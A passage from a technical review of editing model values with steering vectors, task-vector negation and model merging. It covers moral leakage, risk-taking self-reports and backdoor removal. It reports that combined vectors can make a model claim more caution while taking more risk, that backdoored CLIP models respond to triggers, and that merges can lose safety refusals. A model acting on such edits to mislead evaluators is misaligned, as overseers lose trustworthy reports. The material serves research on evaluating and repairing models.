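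People's ratings of morality and grammar for these sentences were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but in Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Its price ratings followed the morality of the act (0.73) much more closely than the real price of the object (0.30).

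Morality affected Qwen's other ratings, but grammar and price did not affect its moral ratings, which agreed almost perfectly with people's (0.97). Many open-weight models showed the same pattern. The large closed models mostly did not, although morality also affected price ratings in the small GPT-5.4 nano. Cho and colleagues found the overlap in the activations of base models too, so assistant training can't be its only source.

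To test whether the moral direction causes the leak, they applied directional ablation while the model gave its ratings. Subtracting the component along the moral direction r once, as usual, did not produce reliable results, even on the moral ratings that it should have disrupted. Cho and colleagues therefore subtracted it twice:

h′ = h − 2(h·r)r

If r = (1, 0) and h = (3, 2), ordinary ablation gives (0, 2) and the doubled version gives (−3, 2). The doubled version reverses the moral signal at full strength instead of deleting it, which makes it closer to steering than to ablation.

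With the doubled version, the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers. Grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated attributes, such as animal size, did not change consistently.

The improvement from reversing the moral signal is a little odd, because if the signal made a wicked person's watch look cheap, reversing it should make the watch look expensive, which is just as wrong. Other layers may carry the signal too, so that reversing it at one layer roughly cancels what the others contribute. That would also explain why removing it once was too weak. The experiment supports a causal link between the moral direction and the other ratings, but it doesn't show that deleting the direction would repair them. It also shows that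 editing a model's morality may change its estimate of a watch's price, a side effect that can't be justified by Schwartz's theory.

### Self-descriptions that move with choices, and some that don't

In one set of experiments, a model's self-descriptions and choices changed together. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, sorted a model's answers to real user questions by whether they expressed one of Schwartz's ten values, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They built one set of vectors this way from ordinary answers and another from answers to prompts that told the model to prioritise the value.

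Han and colleagues mainly tested self-description with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar a described person is to them on a six-point scale. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the score for the target value by an average of 1.86 points with the ordinary vectors and 2.44 with the prompted ones, which is between a third and a half of the available range. When the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, the increases were 1.03 and 1.12, or about a tenth of the range. The comparison favours the questionnaire because Han and colleagues had used it to choose the layer and the strength.

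The vectors also affected what the model did in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games that counts power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering towards power raised both counts, and steering towards benevolence lowered them. Schwartz's theory predicts this, because the two values lie in opposing parts of his circle. The directions common to the ordinary and prompted vectors also roughly reproduced the arrangement of his four larger groups of values (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit).

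The result for risk-taking was very different. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors at the same strength both when models filled in two questionnaires and when they played two games. One questionnaire covers general personality, and the other has direct questions about willingness to take risks. In one game the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon. Going further earns more but risks a loss.

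Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors in nine ways and tested them on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives median effects in multiples of the typical spread among random vectors. The researchers count an effect as real if it exceeds 3.5 times that spread.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
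| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Vectors from the first two rows changed self-descriptions in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and test, but changed choices in none of 40. For example, a model steered in this way calls itself a thrill-seeker but turns over about as many cards as before. Making the vectors up to eight times stronger did not change choices either.

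Vectors built from the model's own choices did the reverse, but that hardly counts as a change in its appetite for risk either. A vector built from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it may have captured only how to play that game boldly.

Only the instruction vectors affected both, so Kocielnik and colleagues checked what they contained. They defined 12 directions for possible shortcuts, such as task wording, answer format and a preference for large quantities, and projected them out of the steering vectors. The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices, too little to count as real at any strength they tried. The own-choice vectors kept 74%. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity directions, which is unsurprising because one of the instructions was to flip as many cards as possible. The researchers acknowledge that wanting more cards may be part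 of taking risks in this game, so 32% may understate how much of the effect reflects risk-taking.

They also took the vectors that change choices and projected out whatever these shared with the vectors that change self-descriptions. If a single appetite for risk drove both choices and self-descriptions, this should have weakened the vectors badly. The instruction and own-choice vectors kept 97% and 92% of their effects on choices, and the instruction vectors kept all of their effect on self-description. The vectors that change self-descriptions overlap far more with one another. Those made from descriptions of a risk-taker kept only 7% of their effect after losing everything they shared with the other self-description vectors.

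Because the directions are nearly independent, they can be combined freely. Adding a choice vector to a sign-reversed self-description vector made reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Such an edit can make a model report more caution while it takes more risk, so a questionnaire would wrongly indicate that the model had become more cautious.

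The effects of steering power and benevolence carried over to choices, but those of steering risk-taking did not. This may have more to do with the tests than with how the vectors were built. Han and colleagues started from the model's own answers, while most of the risk vectors started from written descriptions, but one of the risk methods also averaged over the model's own answers, and it failed too. In an adventure game, the options are sentences, so a vector that favours the language of power can favour the option to seize the throne. In the risk test, the model chose a number of cards, and a number contains no such language. If this is the explanation, value vectors work partly by changing which words the model favours, and they will have less effect on decisions about quantities, prices or dates. Testing the same value vector on both kinds of choice would settle this, but nobody has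 done so.

### Fitting a model to one person's values

A steering vector might be useful even if it doesn't deeply change the model's values, for instance to give advice that suits the person asking. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared steering with preference training for this purpose. They selected 152 people whose answers to Schwartz's questionnaire differed widely and wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. For each person and scenario, a classifier picked the two relevant values that mattered most to that person.

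The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards those two values, named them in the prompt, or used LoRA-DPO. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices, and DPO trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better. They trained one set of matrices for each value. A judge model rated which values each answer expressed, and the match is the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's own priorities.

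| Method | Match with the person's values | Logic of the answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Whole value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Relevant values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and relevant values in the prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO and relevant values in the prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

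Steering alone achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from preference training, a good result for a method that requires no training. However, a short prompt did slightly better and harmed the reasoning less. Steering is most useful when added to the prompt, though even there it lowers the logic score the most. The judge may have overstated some of that loss. Human raters gave the combination of LoRA-DPO and prompting 3.88 for logic, while the judge gave it 3.41, but nobody made the same check for steering.

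Readers may also notice only a modest difference. In a separate study, people rated how strongly answers expressed the targeted values on a six-point scale. The average rating was 4.44 without the values in the prompt and 4.62 with them.

Power, achievement and the other self-enhancement values were the hardest to steer towards. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's default preference for caution and helping others. If so, steering is weakest where the desired value differs most from the model's existing values.

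This method is also hard to write into the weights because it depends on choosing two vectors for each question, and a vector embedded in the weights is the same for every question. Embedding all of a person's priorities at once would lose that selection. When values were supplied through prompts, selecting the relevant ones worked better than giving the whole profile. Using more than two vectors also tended to dilute each one and make the text less coherent.

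### Trying to move one value alone

Combining vectors is harder still when the values conflict. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered models towards two values at once and found that when the values were opposed, the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. Some of this is unavoidable, because no answer can fully satisfy two opposed values. But the vectors can also interfere with each other, because each contains something besides the value it is meant to represent.

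Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, ran into this problem with 21 workplace values, including integrity, confidentiality and innovation. They first built a vector for each value by contrasting answers that respected all the values relevant to a scenario with answers that violated them. The 21 vectors were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 on three models. They mostly captured obedience to the listed values in general.

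To isolate one value, Mittal and colleagues generated two answers to the same scenario, one from a prompt that listed every relevant value and one from a prompt that left out the target value. They kept a pair only if a judge model found that the first answer complied with the target value, the second did not, and both complied with at least half of the other values. Between 384 and 803 pairs per model passed, out of about 2,965. The average overlap between vectors, ignoring sign, fell to about 0.1 on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and to 0.45 on Phi-3.5-mini.

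Using the new vectors alongside a prompt, rather than the prompt alone, raised the share of scenarios in which the model complied with every relevant value from 67.4% to 69.6% on Qwen, from 72.1% to 75.2% on Mistral and from 60.5% to 72.6% on Phi. The gains on Qwen and Mistral were too small to rule out chance.

But these results came from a single vector, averaged over the pairs for all 21 values and applied to every scenario. If a separate vector for each value controlled that value, using only the vectors relevant to each scenario should work better. In the comparison without the prompt, this improved compliance slightly on Mistral and lowered it on Qwen and Phi.

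A more direct test compared how much steering changed the target value with how much it changed the others. On Qwen and Mistral, compliance with the target value fell on average. On Phi it rose, but by less than half as much as the other values moved up or down. So these experiments showed no independent control, even where the vectors were almost perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions allowed separate control of agreement and praise in the first section, but evidently they do not guarantee it. Later layers can mix the directions, and values such as confidentiality and innovation may conflict within the scenario.

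### From changed answers to a changed value

Most of these studies draw conclusions about a model's values from changes in its answers. This inference is weakest for questionnaires. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Value Portrait* that models have probably seen the standard questionnaires in training, and that abstract items written for people may not reflect how a model behaves in concrete situations.

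They also found a problem with judging values from text. They took samples from two existing collections in which people or models had labelled texts with values, and asked new participants how similar each text was to their own thoughts. If a text really expresses benevolence, benevolent people should identify with it more than others do. Only 5% of the items in one collection and 10% in the other fitted their labels. What looks like an expression of a value to a reader is often not what people who hold that value think. The same doubt applies to every score above that comes from a judge model, including the match with people's value profiles. (How people respond to a text is, admittedly, an uncertain guide to what it reveals about a model.)

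One response is to define values purely by behaviour, so that having a value just means choosing in a certain way across a wide enough range of situations. There is a good case for this, since we judge other people's values largely by what they do, and what a model does is also what matters to someone who relies on it. The definition also makes sense of the risk-taking results. If a model describes itself as bold but plays cautiously, we don't need to ask whether it "really" likes risk. On this view, it has one disposition that governs its self-descriptions and another that governs its play, so predictions about its play should be based on observing how it plays.

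On this reading, a shortcut does not disqualify a vector either. If a preference for large quantities produced risk-taking in every situation where risk matters, it would be equivalent to an appetite for risk. The own-choice vectors fall short because their effect mostly disappeared when the game changed, which a behavioural test can detect without any geometric analysis.

Tests are finite, so two vectors can have the same effect on every question in a test and different effects on the next one. On Qwen, a vector optimised for the right answers gained almost as much on its target as the activation-based vectors did, and the difference appeared only when Abootorabi and colleagues tested the other values. Internal evidence is useful because it can hint at such differences before anyone has thought of a question that would reveal them. A defender of the behavioural reading can accept this, because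 on that reading the geometry is a clue to future behaviour, and behaviour remains the final standard.

Neither a higher questionnaire score nor bolder play in one game meets this standard. Power and benevolence come closest, because the vectors of Han, Lim and colleagues moved both self-descriptions and conduct in adventure games in the expected directions. A stronger test would apply one such vector at one strength and measure its effect on moral judgements, self-descriptions and several unrelated tasks, some with only numbers as options. Kocielnik and colleagues did much of this for risk-taking, and the vectors built from descriptions of a disposition failed.

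## Subtracting a task vector: from toxic text to robot skills

A task vector changes the model's weights, unlike a steering vector. To weaken a trait, a developer trains a copy of the model to have more of it, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and most later work follows the same procedure.

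### The arithmetic of negation

Negation subtracts the task vector τ (the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights) at some strength α:

W′ = W − ατ

Suppose a model has only two weights, which start at (1, 1), and fine-tuning on toxic comments moves them to (3, 2). The task vector is (2, 1), and subtracting it at half strength gives

W′ = (1, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 1) = (0, 0.5)

No training run produced the weights that result from subtracting a task vector. The method relies on the assumption that if a step in one direction makes a model more toxic, a step in the opposite direction makes it less toxic. This is generally true for very small steps, but it isn't guaranteed for large ones.

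What happens to the model's other skills depends on how far their own task vectors overlap with the one subtracted. Suppose earlier training taught a second skill by moving the weights by (1, −2). The dot product with (2, 1) is 2 − 2 = 0, so the two vectors are perpendicular and the edit leaves that skill untouched. If the second skill's vector was (1, 1) instead, the edit moves the weights back along it:

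share of the update lost = (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 0.75

That skill loses three quarters of its update. In real networks, though, a skill depends on more than how far the weights have moved along one line.

### Forgetting pictures and toxic comments

Ilharco and colleagues first tested negation on CLIP, a family of models that match images to descriptions. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs or handwritten digits, and subtracted each task vector from the original model. As a control, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives averages over the eight tasks for ViT-L/14, the largest of their three models.

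| Edit | Accuracy on the target task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Training the model to do worse on the target | 3.9% | 16.3% |

Subtracting the task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 percentage points. The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did but hardly affected target accuracy. The forgetting therefore depends on the vector's direction, while the drop on ImageNet may result only from moving the weights that far.

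The small loss on ImageNet is partly due to the experiment's design, because the protocol requires the edited model to keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on the control task (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025, *NegMerge*). The main finding is how much target accuracy the researchers could remove within that limit.

The text experiment used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1, which made 57% of its output toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Out of 1,000 generated texts, the share that a classifier labelled toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

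The model became only slightly less fluent. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic texts and a perplexity of 17.2. Training the model to do worse on toxic comments eliminated toxic output but raised perplexity above ten billion, which means the model was producing gibberish.

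These results are good for an edit that takes so little compute, but they concern a behaviour rather than values. GPT-2 is not an assistant, and a toxicity classifier doesn't measure whether a model judges cruelty to be wrong. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles also doesn't measure whether the model can still write dialogue for an angry character. The recipe has since become a standard unlearning method for language models. In the version that *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes, the developer trains the copy on the unwanted material until it overfits, then subtracts the whole vector.

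### How much protection perpendicular vectors give

Task vectors for different tasks turned out to be nearly perpendicular in the 2022 experiments, except where the tasks were alike, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. This suggested an explanation for why negation did so little damage elsewhere. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, later proved a limit on that damage. If one subtracts the vector for task i, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on another task j rises by at most

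L × C × (3/2 + ε)

Here C is an upper limit on the squared length of the task vectors, L measures how sharply the loss on task j curves, and ε measures the largest overlap between any two vectors. When all the vectors are perpendicular, ε is zero.

So the theorem limits the damage more tightly when vectors are nearly perpendicular, but it doesn't promise that other tasks escape unharmed. Even at ε = 0 the limit is 1.5 × L × C. If we scale ε so that two identical vectors of the maximum length score 1, making them perpendicular lowers the limit only from 2.5 to 1.5 times L × C. Short vectors and gently curving losses matter at least as much. (This is a worst case, and the actual damage can be far smaller.)

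The proof assumes that each fine-tuning run has reached a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss, that the losses curve gently throughout the region the edit crosses, and that the strengths are non-negative and sum to one. Editing a broad value could easily violate the second assumption, because changing how a model behaves in thousands of situations probably takes a larger update than teaching it to recognise cars. It is even more likely that a broad value overlaps too much with other tasks for the limit to be useful. Honesty matters when a model summarises a report, gives medical advice or admits a mistake, so training that changes its honesty probably changes weights that those tasks also use. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' experiments in the first section, where fine-tuning on one value shifted others.

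In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a one-layer transformer and simple yes-or-no tasks, negation can remove one task and preserve another if the two are unrelated or contradictory. Their guarantee doesn't extend to aligned tasks, where learning one helps with the other.

They illustrated the difference with coloured digits that a model had to classify as odd or even, with colour as a possible clue. They added the task vector for one set of digits to the model, then looked for the strength at which subtracting a second set's vector best removed that task while keeping the first. When the tasks were irrelevant to each other, accuracy fell to 50% (chance) on the unwanted task and stayed at 95% on the other. When the tasks were aligned, the best strength was zero, because every subtraction they tried gave a worse trade-off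 than no subtraction, and the model still scored 91% on the unwanted task.

Sycophancy and helpfulness seem likely to be aligned in this sense, since both involve giving users what they ask for. If they are, it will be hard to separate them by negation.

In the contradictory case, the colours had opposite meanings in the two sets, and after subtraction the model scored 5% on the unwanted set. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was reliably giving the wrong answer. Subtracting flattery might similarly produce a model that harshly criticises every poem, which is worth checking for, since the goal is presumably an honest reviewer.

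### Ten robot skills, removed one at a time

The most thorough check of how negation affects other abilities comes from robotics. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The main model could perform ten tasks in a simulated kitchen. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on only that task, subtracted the resulting task vector from the ten-task model, and tested the edited model 20 times on each of the ten tasks.

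At full strength, five of the subtractions suppressed the target and left the other skills with 58% of their original success rate on average. Three failed to suppress the target. The other two suppressed it but also destroyed all nine other skills.

For the five skills that they could suppress, Wang and colleagues then chose the best strength for each and repeated the test from new starting positions:

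| Skill removed | Strength | Target successes | Average share of success kept by the other nine | Success rate of the worst-affected skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
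| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

Someone who tested only the targets would call all five edits a complete success. The suppression is also specific to the vector. A random change of the same size lowered success on the middle drawer only from 100% to 75%. Nor does it depend on the wording of the instruction, at least for the three paraphrases the researchers tried: the unedited model succeeded on 80% to 95% of attempts with them, and the edited model on none. (A short relearning test suggested that the skill was masked rather than gone.)

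The side effects are hard to reconcile with the idea that subtracting a task vector spares skills whose vectors are perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity between the ten task vectors averaged 0.011 and never exceeded 0.018, so by the two-weight arithmetic, subtracting one should have barely affected the other skills. Across 56 combinations of removed skill and tested skill, vector similarity had almost no relationship with the damage (a rank correlation of −0.03).

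The vectors were just as close to perpendicular in three other groups of tasks, but no subtraction in those groups was selective. In one group, every task is to pick up an object and put it in a basket. Success on three of the four target tasks fell to 10% or below, but success on the tasks meant to be preserved averaged only 5.8%. The obvious explanation is that the tasks share movements, though Wang and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis.

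They also took five pairs of skills and gradually increased the strength of the edit, looking for a point where the robot succeeded at the target skill at most 20% of the time and at the other skill at least 50% of the time. Only two pairs had such a point. Whether an edit looks selective can depend entirely on which other skill is tested. With the plate-pushing skill removed at full strength, the robot could still put a bowl on the cabinet every time, but it put the cream cheese in the bowl on only 5% of attempts.

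Wang and colleagues also subtracted two vectors together, as someone correcting several traits might, and scaled them down to keep the total change about the same size. Success on the remaining skills fell to 10%, and with three or more vectors the robot could do nothing. When they repeated the training for the middle-drawer vector with the data in a different order, the same full-strength subtraction left success rates of 0%, 70% and 5% in three runs. The right strength for one vector may therefore be wrong for another built in the same way.

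Methods that train the model to remove a skill did not always do better than negation. Removing the middle-drawer skill by negation lowered average success on the other nine skills from 93% to 74%. A training method that also used examples of the skills to keep lowered it to 88%, and another training method lowered it to 66%.

### From robots to language models

The robot results are more relevant to language models than they may seem. The main robot model is built around a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Subtracting the vector only from the vision-and-language part was enough to suppress the middle-drawer skill, and it left average success on three other skills at 70%, compared with 38% after the full subtraction. Robot errors build up because each movement changes the next camera image. A language model similarly reads its own earlier tokens, and when it works as an agent, it must also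 deal with the results of its earlier actions.

Still, the percentages probably don't carry over to chatbots. Small errors matter more for a robot, which fails the task if it misses the drawer handle by a centimetre, than for a chatbot, which can choose a slightly clumsy phrase and still answer the question. Chatbots also learn from far more varied data than a robot with ten tasks, so they may have more than one way to do the same thing.

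The edits were much more selective on a larger robot model, OpenVLA-7B. Wang and colleagues count its average success of 51% on other skills as weak protection, but the unedited model wasn't very good to begin with. If we exclude a task that it completed only 10% of the time, the edits reduced average success on other skills from 77% to 68%, while success on all three targeted skills fell to zero. These figures are rough, with only ten attempts per combination, and success on one other skill still dropped from 70% to 30%.

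The need to test many other behaviours one by one does carry over. The 2022 experiments had one control task for images and one for text. If Wang and colleagues had tested only the bowl-on-cabinet task after removing plate-pushing, they would have missed the damage to the cream-cheese task. An edit against sycophancy would likewise need separate tests of politeness, agreement with true claims, willingness to follow instructions and so on.

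### What the refinements need to know beforehand

Later methods try to find a cleaner vector to subtract. They all need examples of the target or a way to generate them, and most of the evidence comes from image models.

The accuracy that remains on the target task after negation can vary by up to 15 points depending on the training settings. NegMerge addresses this by fine-tuning 10 to 30 copies of the model with different settings and keeping only the entries that have the same sign in every task vector. For example, (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 2) agree in sign on the first entry but not the second, so averaging the first and setting the second to zero gives (2, 0). On ViT-L/14, this lowered target accuracy from 19.2% to 17.3% with no further loss on ImageNet. The gain is modest, but the edit changes only 5–10% of the weights, compared with 50–60% for other ways of combining the vectors. The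 method needs examples of what to forget but none of what to keep.

Changing how the copy was trained had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues also tested fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model, in which outputs change in proportion to the weights, so reversing an update comes closer to reversing its effect. On their smallest CLIP model, subtracting a single vector trained this way left target accuracy at 8.9%, compared with 23.6% for an ordinary vector.

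Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, do without a separately trained copy. They start with a model that learned wanted and unwanted material together and try to find the unwanted part of its task vector. To do so, they run the model on examples of both kinds and record which directions each occupies in the activations at every layer. They then subtract the part of the task vector that acts on the unwanted directions, but hold back where the two kinds overlap. The share they take out along each direction is

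g = 1 ÷ (1 + γ + λσ²)

where σ is 0 for a direction that only the unwanted material uses and 1 for one that it shares completely with the rest. The settings γ and λ control how cautious the edit is. With γ = 0 and λ = 3, the edit takes out all of an unshared direction and a quarter of a fully shared one.

Tang and colleagues removed groups such as trees or vehicles from a classifier trained to recognise 100 kinds of object. Ordinary negation lowered accuracy on new images of the remaining kinds to 73%, while the best version of their method kept it at 79%, close to the 81% of a model retrained without the group. In a preliminary test on Llama-3.2-3B, their method was also slightly better at forgetting than the strongest alternative they ran, with almost the same general usefulness. It needs the model's original weights and examples of both what to remove and what to keep.

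Before any edit, it also scores how separable the unwanted material is. The method can't remove a random set of photos, because they have no concept in common. When Tang and colleagues used it to forget half of the tree photos, it lowered accuracy on both halves alike. This is a problem when deleting private records but helps when editing a value, where the aim is to change the disposition and not just the model's response to particular examples.

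The cleanest removals so far involve backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) planted triggers in CLIP models, such as a small patch that makes the model assign any image to one chosen category. The researchers then briefly trained the infected model on 2,000 more images with the trigger and subtracted the resulting change in weights. On average, this removed 99% of the backdoor's effect and kept 96% of the accuracy on ordinary images.

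They attribute this to the model's weights splitting into two parts, one that affects only clean images and one that affects only images with the trigger. Measurements of how much the two parts interfere supported this explanation. A backdoor suits such a split unusually well because it does nothing without the trigger. Honesty and kindness have no trigger, and they matter in nearly every conversation. A narrower disposition, such as agreeing with users who state their political views, falls in between, so it may be a better candidate for negation than sycophancy as a whole.

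A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it from the infected model and some clean images. Abdelraheem and colleagues did this for three types of attack on a smaller CLIP model and reduced each one's success rate to below 1%, though accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 6 points. They couldn't reconstruct the trigger for a fourth attack, BadCLIP, so they had no vector to subtract. When they had examples with the real trigger, the same method reduced BadCLIP's success rate on a larger model from 99.97% to 0.14%. A developer who suspects a language model has a hidden disposition, but can't get it to appear, would also have no vector to subtract.

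## Merging models: gaining a personality, losing safety training

People usually merge models to combine their skills, whereas subtracting a task vector removes something from a model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports that merged models have topped public leaderboards. Someone who merges a chatbot with a medical model wants the medical knowledge, and any change in the chatbot's values is a side effect. A developer can also try to change those values deliberately, by merging in a model trained to have a particular character.

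### Averaging, TIES and DARE

Averaging only works on closely related models. One can reorder the hidden units inside a network, rewiring their connections to match, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch therefore keep similar features in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep the same order, and they also stay close together. If L limits how sharply the loss curves and both models have finished training, Song and Zheng give the bound

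loss of the average − mean of the two losses ≤ (L ÷ 8) × (distance between the models)²

Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage. But the bound doesn't guarantee that a merge will keep a value that only one of the models has. If one parent refuses dangerous requests and the other does not, a merge that refuses half of them can still satisfy the bound.

Averaging also lets changes cancel. Suppose fine-tuning changed three weights of one model by (0.8, −0.1, 0.3) and the same three weights of another by (−0.6, −0.5, 0.4). The plain average is (0.1, −0.3, 0.35), so almost nothing remains of either model's change to the first weight. TIES, a method designed to reduce this interference, works in three steps:

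1. Trim each model's changes to the largest ones. Keeping two of three leaves (0.8, 0, 0.3) and (−0.6, −0.5, 0).
2. Choose a sign for each weight by adding up what is left. The sums are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, so the signs are plus, minus and plus.
3. Average only the non-zero changes that have the chosen sign. The result is (0.8, −0.5, 0.3).

The merged model keeps the first model's whole change to the first weight and discards the second model's. TIES chooses between conflicting changes by their size, regardless of their importance, so if the second model's caution depended on that weight, the merged model may lose that caution.

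DARE drops each change at random with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the first model's changes might become (1.6, 0, 0.6). Each entry's average over many draws equals its original value, but two thinned-out sets of changes overlap in fewer places. Developers can then add the results or pass them to TIES.

### Ten personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, used merging to give a model a personality. They used 100,000 dialogues that express high or low levels of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the dialogues for each trait and level, then subtracted the original weights from each copy to get ten task vectors. To test the merged models, they interviewed them with a standard 44-item personality inventory and had a GPT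 model score the answers from 1 to 5.

Adding one vector at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0 changed the matching trait smoothly, with a correlation above 0.9 between strength and score. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. At strength 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it reach its goals, and at strength 2 it wrote to the user, "you're just a pawn in my game". Its ability to follow instructions stayed about the same throughout.

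Combining traits worked less well. Across all 32 combinations of high and low levels of the five traits, each tested at four strengths, the average correlation between the intended strength and the score fell to 0.58. Merging with TIES did not help (also 0.58), while DARE raised the correlation to 0.65. Describing the desired personality in the prompt instead gave 0.83. Merging likely did worse because the ten vectors overlap. Their cosine similarities were above 0.3, probably because all of them also contain whatever the models learned about chatting in that style.

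Subtraction shows the same overlap. In Sun and colleagues' scores, subtracting a low-trait vector left all five traits below their starting levels, although they write that it raised the trait. For example, subtracting low agreeableness lowered agreeableness from 4.24 to 3.60. The edited models also began to answer with disclaimers that they have no feelings, so the subtraction seems to have removed some of their ability to talk about themselves.

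The vectors carried over to other models. Merging the extraversion vector into a model trained to play Beethoven raised its extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. Asked whether it was sometimes shy, the merged model replied, "I am not shy. I am a master of my craft." Although the vectors came from English dialogues, the extraversion vector also raised scores from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one. The low-extraversion vector lowered them by only 0.15 and 0.12, respectively. In a model that also accepts images, the vectors changed how favourably it described photographs. All these models descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so the results do not show that a personality vector would work in an unrelated model.

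These results also mostly concern how a model describes itself. Steering vectors made from descriptions of a risk-taker changed a model's self-descriptions without changing its choices, and personality vectors may have the same limit. A merged model that claims to use people as pawns has not yet been tested in a situation where it could.

### One unsafe ingredient

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (*Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, 2024) were the first to measure how merging affects safety training. They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general assistant, with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model that answers many dangerous requests. They then gave the merged models 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a classifier to label each answer as safe or unsafe.

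| Model | Safe answers | Accuracy on biology and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| OpenBioLLM | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| TIES merge, settings chosen by exhaustive search | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| TIES merge, settings tuned on biology questions | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| TIES merge, settings tuned on biology and safety questions | 96.0% | 73.6% |

All three merges knew more biology than either parent, so a test of biology alone would give no reason to reject any of them. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", slightly overstates the result for this pair, since even the least safe TIES merge was safer than the midpoint between its parents (73.1%). It fits the three-model merge better. Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH gave safe answers to 92%, 80% and 65% of the prompts, but a TIES merge of all three, tuned only for skill, gave safe answers to 49%, fewer than any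 of its parents. Adding safety questions to the tuning raised that to 77%.

The repair takes little compute because it tunes only a few settings, such as how much each model contributes. Hammoud and colleagues generated the safety questions with an uncensored model and used refusals from the models being merged as the target answers. With 200 examples of each kind instead of 1,000, the Llama merge still reached 95.6%. The method requires at least one of the original models to refuse such questions.

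### Adding an alignment vector

A year later, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, restored safety without any tuning. They took a base model, a domain expert trained from it, and the official assistant version of the same base. They call the expert's task vector the domain vector and the assistant's the alignment vector, and they added both at full strength:

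W′ = W_base + τ_domain + τ_alignment

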